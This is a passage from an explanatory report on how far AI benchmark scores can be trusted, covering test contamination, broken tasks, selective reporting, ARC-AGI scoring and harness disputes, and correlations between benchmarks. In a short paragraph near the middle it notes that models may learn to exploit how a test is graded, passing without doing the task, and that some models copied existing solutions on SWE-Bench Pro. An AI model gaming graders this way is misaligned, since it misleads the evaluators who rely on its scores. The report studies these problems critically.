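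The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough at maths not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even a contaminated model can have real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

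### Old questions with new numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers but the same reasoning. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

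Their best-known experiment added remarks that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut one model's accuracy by over 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, became significantly less accurate. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

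The results for changed numbers were weaker than they looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 models, using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, so some models may have done worse because the arithmetic was harder. Zhang's team had foreseen this problem and discarded new questions until the sizes of the answers matched.

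Newer models also cope better with distractions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports an August test on the same 100 problems, in which irrelevant material caused only GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to collapse. Models still broke down on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say there is no answer. A test in which every question has an answer doesn't measure this skill, so a model can get full marks without having learned it.

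### Practising for a test without seeing it

A developer can train for a test without using any of its questions, by producing thousands of tasks in the same style and rewarding the model for solving them. Sutskever suspects companies do this before a launch. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that training methods can also become fitted to popular benchmarks over time without anyone planning it, because researchers keep the methods that raise scores.

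This kind of practice helps as much on a fresh copy of the test as on the original, so a fresh copy won't reveal it. Researchers need a test of the same ability in an unfamiliar form, such as the kiwi problems when they first appeared. Once such a test is public, developers can train for it too. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) describes two ways of further training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The model's score on GSM-Symbolic rose from 52.9% to 70.7% after training on step-by-step solutions, and to 79.6% after training on the logical relationships in problems. The second method may have taught the model to reason better, as its inventors believe, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether the model reasons better or is only better prepared for this type of question.

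A model that has practised on thousands of word problems and can now solve new ones has learned to solve word problems, so not all such practice is cheating. But the gain is not evidence of something broader, such as general reasoning, when the practice covered only one form of reasoning.

### Publishing the best of several results

A company can also raise its published score without changing the model. Suppose a model's score varies between prompts and settings with a standard deviation of two points. If the company tries ten settings and publishes the best result, it can expect a score about three points above the model's average.

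Mirzadeh and colleagues found a gap of more than 12 points between the best and worst results of Google's Gemma2-9B on 50 versions of the same 100 questions. To keep a company's choice of settings from inflating its scores, an outsider can test every model under settings fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues did this and warned that their scores might fall below the published ones, because they had not picked the best prompt for each model. Without such a check, readers would need to know how many settings a company tried, and companies have little reason to tell them.

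### Tests with broken tasks

Faulty tasks accounted for a large part of the apparent plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and its repair has to pass tests it can't see. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026.

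OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In many cases, the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the exact name of a new function, so they rejected repairs that worked. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so a best score of 81% left little room for improvement.

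Some models could solve the faulty problems anyway because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three leading models about every task in the benchmark, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including the line numbers.

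OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. But 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Although models may have passed some of these tasks by guessing well, the recent gains on this benchmark are poor evidence of better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice too. It used AI agents and a researcher to look for faults in the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and had five engineers review each suspect task separately. The agents and researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and the engineers 34.1%. As before, some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests checked too little to catch incomplete repairs, so faults could raise a score as well as lower it.

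If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, a model with the published score of 80.3%, or about 587 passes, must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. The engineers judged that about 69 of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with strict tests or poor descriptions. It may have guessed or remembered what the project's maintainers wanted. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but it was less frequent and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

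The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's figures, which come to about 23% to 25% of the tasks when those that were too easy to pass are left out.

Mathematicians make similar mistakes. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that, after people checked them, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. If every one of those errors made the accepted answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 58% before the correction.

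Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed much the same. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well but were a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do. Comparing a score from 2025 with one from late 2026 also risks counting Epoch's corrections as progress by the models.

A model can also raise its score by exploiting how a test is graded. Training rewards whatever earns a pass, so a model may learn to pass without doing the task. Evaluators usually detect this by reading what the model did, then close the loophole and run the test again, which can erase the gain even though the model has not changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding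 that some models had copied existing solutions.

### Do hidden tests last longer?

If models max out benchmarks mainly because they have memorised the questions, tests with hidden questions should take longer to max out. Akhtar and colleagues checked this in their study of saturation, which recorded 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks, such as age, size, who wrote them and whether their data was public. Most of the benchmarks had appeared in at least five reports from major developers.

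They call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are both too close to tell apart and near the test's apparent ceiling. To measure this, they take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ and divide the gap between them by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*]

The saturation index is then exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high. For a test with *n* questions, the index uses *m* = √*n* instead of *m* = *n*, so that test size doesn't dominate the result.

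The choice of *m* greatly affects the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. With *m* = √500, the standard error of that gap is about 3.4 points and the index is very high, at 0.92. With *m* = 500, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index is low, at only 0.14. The formula also does not account for how close the best score is to the maximum, so five models stuck at 40% could get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues would in principle call that stagnation rather than saturation, but they admit that the two are often hard to separate in practice.

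Of the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the very high group. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this trend could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than those written by crowdworkers, but they were also newer. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as often as those with open answers.

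Hiding the test data made no clear difference to how often benchmarks saturated, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data. If half of all benchmarks saturate whether or not their data is hidden, two or fewer in a group of eight will be saturated about one time in seven. So even if hiding the data halved the saturation rate, the effect could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample this small.

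If the result holds up in a larger sample, one explanation would be that contamination is not the main reason benchmarks saturate. Models may have become good at the tasks, in which case they should also do well on hidden questions. GSM1k supports this for school maths, since the leading models of 2024 did about as well on questions they could not have seen as on public ones.

The other explanation is that developers train their models on problems similar to those in the hidden tests. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this once the format and subject are widely known. Akhtar and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the models' scores converge because developers have worked toward the same fixed target for years. Secrecy also has practical limits, since Zhang's team had to send their private problems to the developers' own servers to test the models.

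The saturation index can't show whether a higher score comes from ability or from exposure to the test, because it measures only how close the top scores are, not how the models achieved them. So even if benchmarks with hidden test data saturate just as soon as public ones, that would be a poor reason to stop hiding the data, since hiding it can still prevent memorised answers from inflating a score.

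### Whether the test measures what its name says

A benchmark lacks construct validity if it measures something other than the ability it is named after, even if its questions are secret and its answer key is perfect. To find out how well researchers establish construct validity, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

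Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied wholly or partly on whatever questions were easiest to obtain. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

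Two reviewers judging the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies released themselves. But even if any of these figures were far off, many benchmarks would still have little evidence that they measure the abilities they are named for.

GSM8K's creators offered it as a test of informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic, so if its score rises by ten points, any of the three skills may have improved. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school maths, but they think contamination has probably helped to raise its scores over time, and that an analysis of the models' errors would have made it more useful. They also want people to be clearer when they move from claims about maths problems to claims about logical reasoning. Because GSM-Symbolic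 uses larger numbers, a failure of arithmetic could be mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

### Which gains survive

Large gains are much stronger evidence of improved ability than small ones. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points. Broken tasks can account for at most 34 of those points, even if models went from failing all of them to passing all of them, so at least 23 points must come from sound tasks. Some of that remaining gain could still come from memory or practice on similar tasks, but OpenAI's milder findings on contamination make memory an unlikely explanation for most of it. By contrast, a lead of two or three points over a rival model could come entirely from the choice of settings or a handful of broken tasks.

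The gains on FrontierMath are stronger evidence of ability. Almost all of its problems are private, but OpenAI helped pay for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of them, so there is reason to be cautious about OpenAI's own results. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest when the corrected version came out, according to Epoch AI. Leaked questions or a faulty answer key are unlikely to explain those scores. Solutions to open problems in mathematics are stronger evidence still, because there was no answer to leak.

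Training on similar problems is harder to rule out. Anthropic could have trained Fable on thousands of problems in the style of FrontierMath, and testing it on a private set would not reveal this. A model trained that way would still have learned to solve very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, but its score would be much weaker evidence that it can solve problems that look nothing like the ones it practised.

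## Whether models can solve unfamiliar problems: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make that kind of practice useless. Each puzzle or game in the tests has its own rules, and people can attempt it without special training. All three versions were almost impossible for language models at first. By September 2026, models had scored above 90% on each version, though on the newest only under disputed conditions.

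### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet wants tests of intelligence to measure how efficiently someone acquires a skill. For example, two people might get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after ten years of lessons and the other six months after moving to Madrid. They are equally skilled, but the one in Madrid is probably much better at learning languages.

To tell these two people apart, an examiner would need to know how much practice each had as well as their exam mark, and outsiders rarely know how much practice a language model has had. Chollet therefore set problems intended to be new to everyone. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically acquire before the age of four. It includes the idea that objects persist, basic shapes and simple counting.

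### Two sets of puzzles and a set of games

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that loose squares fall, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the correct result. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

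ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format but requires more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. At each turn the player presses a key or clicks a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

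| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from examples | Infer and combine several rules | Learn a game without instructions |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 3 to 5 minutes | 8 minutes, when successful |
| Early model score | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 3% (o3, 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

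The early scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and ARC Prize's paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the scores for Opus 5.

Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto's blog post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about three months after GPT-5.5. By the end of July, Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled Sol's score. In September, Astra scored 62.7%, double Opus 5's result, in the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models.

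Recordings of the games suggest that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could see what a single action did, but needed to get better at turning it into a rule they could plan with. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff used AI tools to go through 160 recordings and records of the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Opus noticed within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should use them together to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the old arcade game Breakout. In another, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, and it never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule.

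### How a model can prepare for secret puzzles

Chollet and his colleagues questioned what the rising scores on the first two versions showed. In January 2026 they wrote that AI systems could reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covered the subject well enough and the task offered a way to check the answer. In their view, a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't.

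That contrast is too strong, since a good lawyer may reason badly about statistics. But a model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles, which the people who took the ARC-AGI tests had not. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Few private puzzles would then require anything unfamiliar to the model.

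Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions include neither the test's name nor any colours. Yet while solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles. But the public puzzles have been online for years, and knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a private one. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much this exposure raised the scores.

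Small specialised systems are clearer evidence that a score on these puzzles doesn't necessarily reflect general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. By the company's own figures, the model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Training it from scratch and testing it took a little over four hours on a single chip.

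The model's vocabulary has only 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for the layout of the grids, so it can't answer a question or write a sentence. Its developers trained it only on ARC material, including the worked examples from the puzzles they tested it on, but not the answers. They also trained it on recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies of the examples, and built the positions of the cells into the model. A person who solved three-quarters of the puzzles could probably also learn a card game or follow a recipe, but the same score from this model isn't evidence of any other ability.

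The specialist was limited even with grids, solving only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Language models can do a great deal besides ARC puzzles, so the specialist's success doesn't show that they passed in the same narrow way. Testing whether they can cope with something new requires tasks that differ from anything public. ARC Prize therefore kept 110 of its 135 games private and gave many of them mechanics that don't appear in the public ones.

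### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

A player who tries every key in every position may eventually win without understanding the game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores the number of actions as well as the result, using a measure called relative human action efficiency. For a completed level, the score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *h* is the human baseline for that level, in actions, and *a* is the number the model used. A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. As printed in the paper, the formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.

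If the human baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, its score is (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous for inefficient play. A model that took 25 actions would get 64%, and one that took 18 would reach the 115% cap. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that hadn't finished after 100 actions would get zero.

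Later levels count for more in a game's score. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of one and the last a weight of six, out of a total of 21. A player who completes only the first three levels can therefore score at most 6/21, or 29%, however efficiently they play. The overall score is the average across all the games.

Models that perform very differently can therefore get the same score. A model would get 25% if it finished every level in twice as many actions as the baseline, or if it played a quarter of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest. Astra's 62.7% could mean that it completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it completed fewer levels but used fewer extra actions.

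### What "humans solve 100%" means

To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. About ten people tried each of 414 candidate games, seeing it for the first time. A game could qualify only if at least two of them completed every level.

"Humans solve 100%" means that every game in the final set passed this test, not that the average person scored 100% or even that most people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) solved the whole game. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

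OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from recordings of people's games that the average tester scored 48%. That is consistent with ARC Prize's claim. Most attempts ended before the last levels, which carry the most weight. Each level's baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so roughly half of them needed more and lost marks. Alberto's statement that people reliably score above 90% is therefore wrong, at least for the public games.

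*momom2's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, calls the headline comparison, 100% for people and under 1% for AI, "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The complaint about selection has some merit, because a game that only one person in five could finish would still have a 62% chance of being solved by at least two people out of ten. Meeting that threshold shows that someone can solve the game without training, but it is poor evidence that the game is easy.

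momom2 also objects that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best human. That goes too far. A model that needs 41% more actions than the baseline still gets half marks, and the baseline is no longer set by one of the best players. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person on each level, but switched to the median because a lucky choice early in a level could give one player an unbeatable total. The change, together with the higher cap on level scores, raised results by only about half a percentage point.

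On ARC-AGI-2 too, people collectively solve more puzzles than a typical person does. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people took part in its tests and that each puzzle in the final version was solved by at least two of them, but the average score was 60%. The paper also says that 75% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it, though *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another forum post, suggests that this higher figure comes mostly from the large public set. By either measure, Opus 5's 90.4% was well above the average person's score, but below the 100% that the testers achieved collectively.

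### What a model may remember between moves

ARC Prize at first tested every model on ARC-AGI-3 with the same deliberately simple harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The model saw the current game state, chose an action, and could keep its written reply as notes for the next turn. ARC Prize refused to count results from more elaborate harnesses because people might build their own knowledge of the games into them, and a high score could then reflect the designers' intelligence more than the model's. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

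OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the plain harness understated its model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI looked at the recordings and found that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

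The harness also removed the oldest turns once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so about 40 pictures reach that limit. In a long game, Sol therefore lost its early experiments and the conclusions it had drawn from them.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning available from one action to the next. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. With no change to the model itself, its score rose from just over a quarter of the average tester's to about four-fifths.

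Chollet replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were still not allowed, but he accepted general settings that every customer could use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged that different settings for each company could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

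When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. In the Standard harness, where Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%, at its highest reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction, it scored 99.9% at the "high" setting, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% there.

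Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score in the plain harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. Sol's 38.3% is not directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because the two models played different sets of games. ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. Its paper says the private games are much harder than the public ones, while its testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

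The case for the Standard harness is that it gives models from every company the same interface, so differences in their scores are more likely to come from the models. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The case for the Provider Adapter is that customers use models with these memory features, and that the features don't give a model knowledge of the games.

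The Standard harness is more useful for ranking Astra against Claude or Gemini, but the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people. It lets Astra keep its reasoning from one key press to the next, as the people in San Francisco could. A person who forgot their reasoning after every key press would probably have scored far below 48%.

Results with other software suggest that memory and organisation held back earlier models too. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model writes a program to predict what each action will do. The harness checks the program against every move so far, lets the model use it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary programming tool and 99.2% with Schema, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline in the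 Schema runs.

To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues had Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest public games. Its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when it had to describe the rules in prose instead of writing them as a program. ARC Prize doesn't accept results on public games as official, since anyone can study them in advance. But if the result holds on private games, Fable could already work out most of the rules before Astra came out but lacked a reliable way to keep track of them.

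### What Astra's result shows

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% overall and beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many actions as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more experiments than people, even on the games they solved. It now thinks that once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

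A system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) fits that pattern. It completed 143 of the 183 public levels, typically using 77% as many actions as people did on the same levels, but scored only 59.4% overall because of the levels it couldn't complete. The paper mainly argues that performance depends on perceiving the grids rather than on planning. If so, some low scores reflect trouble reading a picture presented as thousands of numbers, which people never had to do. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper rejects this explanation because a suitable harness let models solve some games from the same numbers.

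The human baseline also makes Astra look better in one respect. People got $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to finish quickly but none to save actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is often faster than thinking about it. Astra could reason at length between moves without lowering its score. Its 99.9% run also cost much more, at about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13, before bonuses, for each game a person attempted. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, which is only one measure of efficiency.

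It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize had published examples of the format by July 2025, more than a year before Astra's launch, and a developer could generate similar games for training, just as it could generate puzzles. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't estimate how much this practice might have helped. Because the private games use different mechanics, practice on the public ones would help less than it did with the puzzles, but the habit of testing each control and writing down the rules would still be useful.

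The Decoder raises the same possibility about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although the test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

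Astra has also done well on DiG-bench, another set of unfamiliar games, which hides its rules in short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort in the plain harness that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison. Training on coloured grids alone would not easily explain this result. Public games are weaker evidence than private ones, but DiG-bench appeared only in August, which left OpenAI little time to prepare Astra for it.

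Astra's result is therefore good evidence that a language model can learn the rules of a new game by experimenting and use them to plan. Anyone who thought this was impossible in principle now has to explain how Astra did it. Marcus's explanation was that Astra had built the symbolic models he had long called for.

These games are still easier to learn than most things outside games. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who presses a key once and sees an object turn can rely on the key to do the same in that situation again. A shopkeeper who raises a price and sells less the following week can't tell whether the price or the weather was responsible, and can't restart the week to find out. Each game also has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it, whereas the shopkeeper may have to choose between higher profits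 and keeping her regular customers.

On the day Greg Brockman spoke of the AGI era, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but would not call it AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra passed, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Under a different standard that Chollet suggested in December 2024, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This test has no fixed set of tasks that developers could train a model on. It is also open-ended, because designers might fail to find such a task only because they lacked imagination.

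ARC Prize's next benchmark may depart from that standard. The organization is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Most people can't do either on request. A model that failed such a test might have reached a limit that matters a great deal, but the failure would not show that it was less capable than an ordinary person.

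## Whether gains on one test carry over to others

For most people, a score on ARC-AGI-3, like a score on any benchmark, matters only if it helps predict how the model will do at other things, in this case things other than games. So far, models that do well on one test have usually done well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

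Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. If every pupil in a school, from age 5 to 16, took a spelling test and a swimming test, the good spellers would mostly be the good swimmers, because older pupils do better at both, but practising spelling doesn't help anyone swim. Within a single class, the link would be much weaker. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

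The correlation between scores on two tests can depend heavily on how widely the models' release dates are spread. Suppose average scores on both tests rise by ten points a year, and individual models' scores vary around that trend with a standard deviation of seven points, independently on each test. The correlation would be about 0.81 across models released over five years, but only about 0.15 across models released within one year.

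### Predicting a score on a test the model has not taken

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula to them:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

- *C* is the model's ability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
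- *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep. If they range from easy to very hard, it is shallow.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Psychologists use similar formulas for exam questions. A computer estimates the three quantities by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team had to choose a zero point. They gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65.

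If nobody had given GPT-5 the WinoGrande test, we could still predict its score as 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93%. The same calculation gives 83% for GPT-4, a few points below the 87.5% that OpenAI reported.

On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 6% and GPT-5 33%. The same gain in ability adds 10 points on WinoGrande and 27 on the harder test. A model can therefore improve little on one benchmark and a lot on another even if its underlying ability is a single quantity.

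On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. But those scores had helped to set the abilities and difficulties, so this figure measures how well one number summarises the data and is a weaker test of whether that number can be used to forecast.

Ho and colleagues also ran a stricter check with METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They used about 60% of METR's models to estimate how time horizon rises with ability, then tested the relationship on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The combined score therefore predicted a new measure better than most single tests did, although METR's models span several years and the school problem applies here too.

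Some of the formula's errors differ by company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies have concentrated on different skills.

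### One large factor and one called "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an ordinary average. The second was only borderline significant, meaning it accounted for not much more variation than the same method would find in random numbers.

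A model has a high value on the second factor if it is good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively poor at video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic made the five models with the highest values, and OpenAI made the five with the lowest.

The figure of about half depends on which models and tests researchers include and how they treat gaps in the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which the first factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in one set of scores and about 80% in another. Epoch's analyst estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which could have made the models look more consistent than they are.

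### What else could make scores rise together

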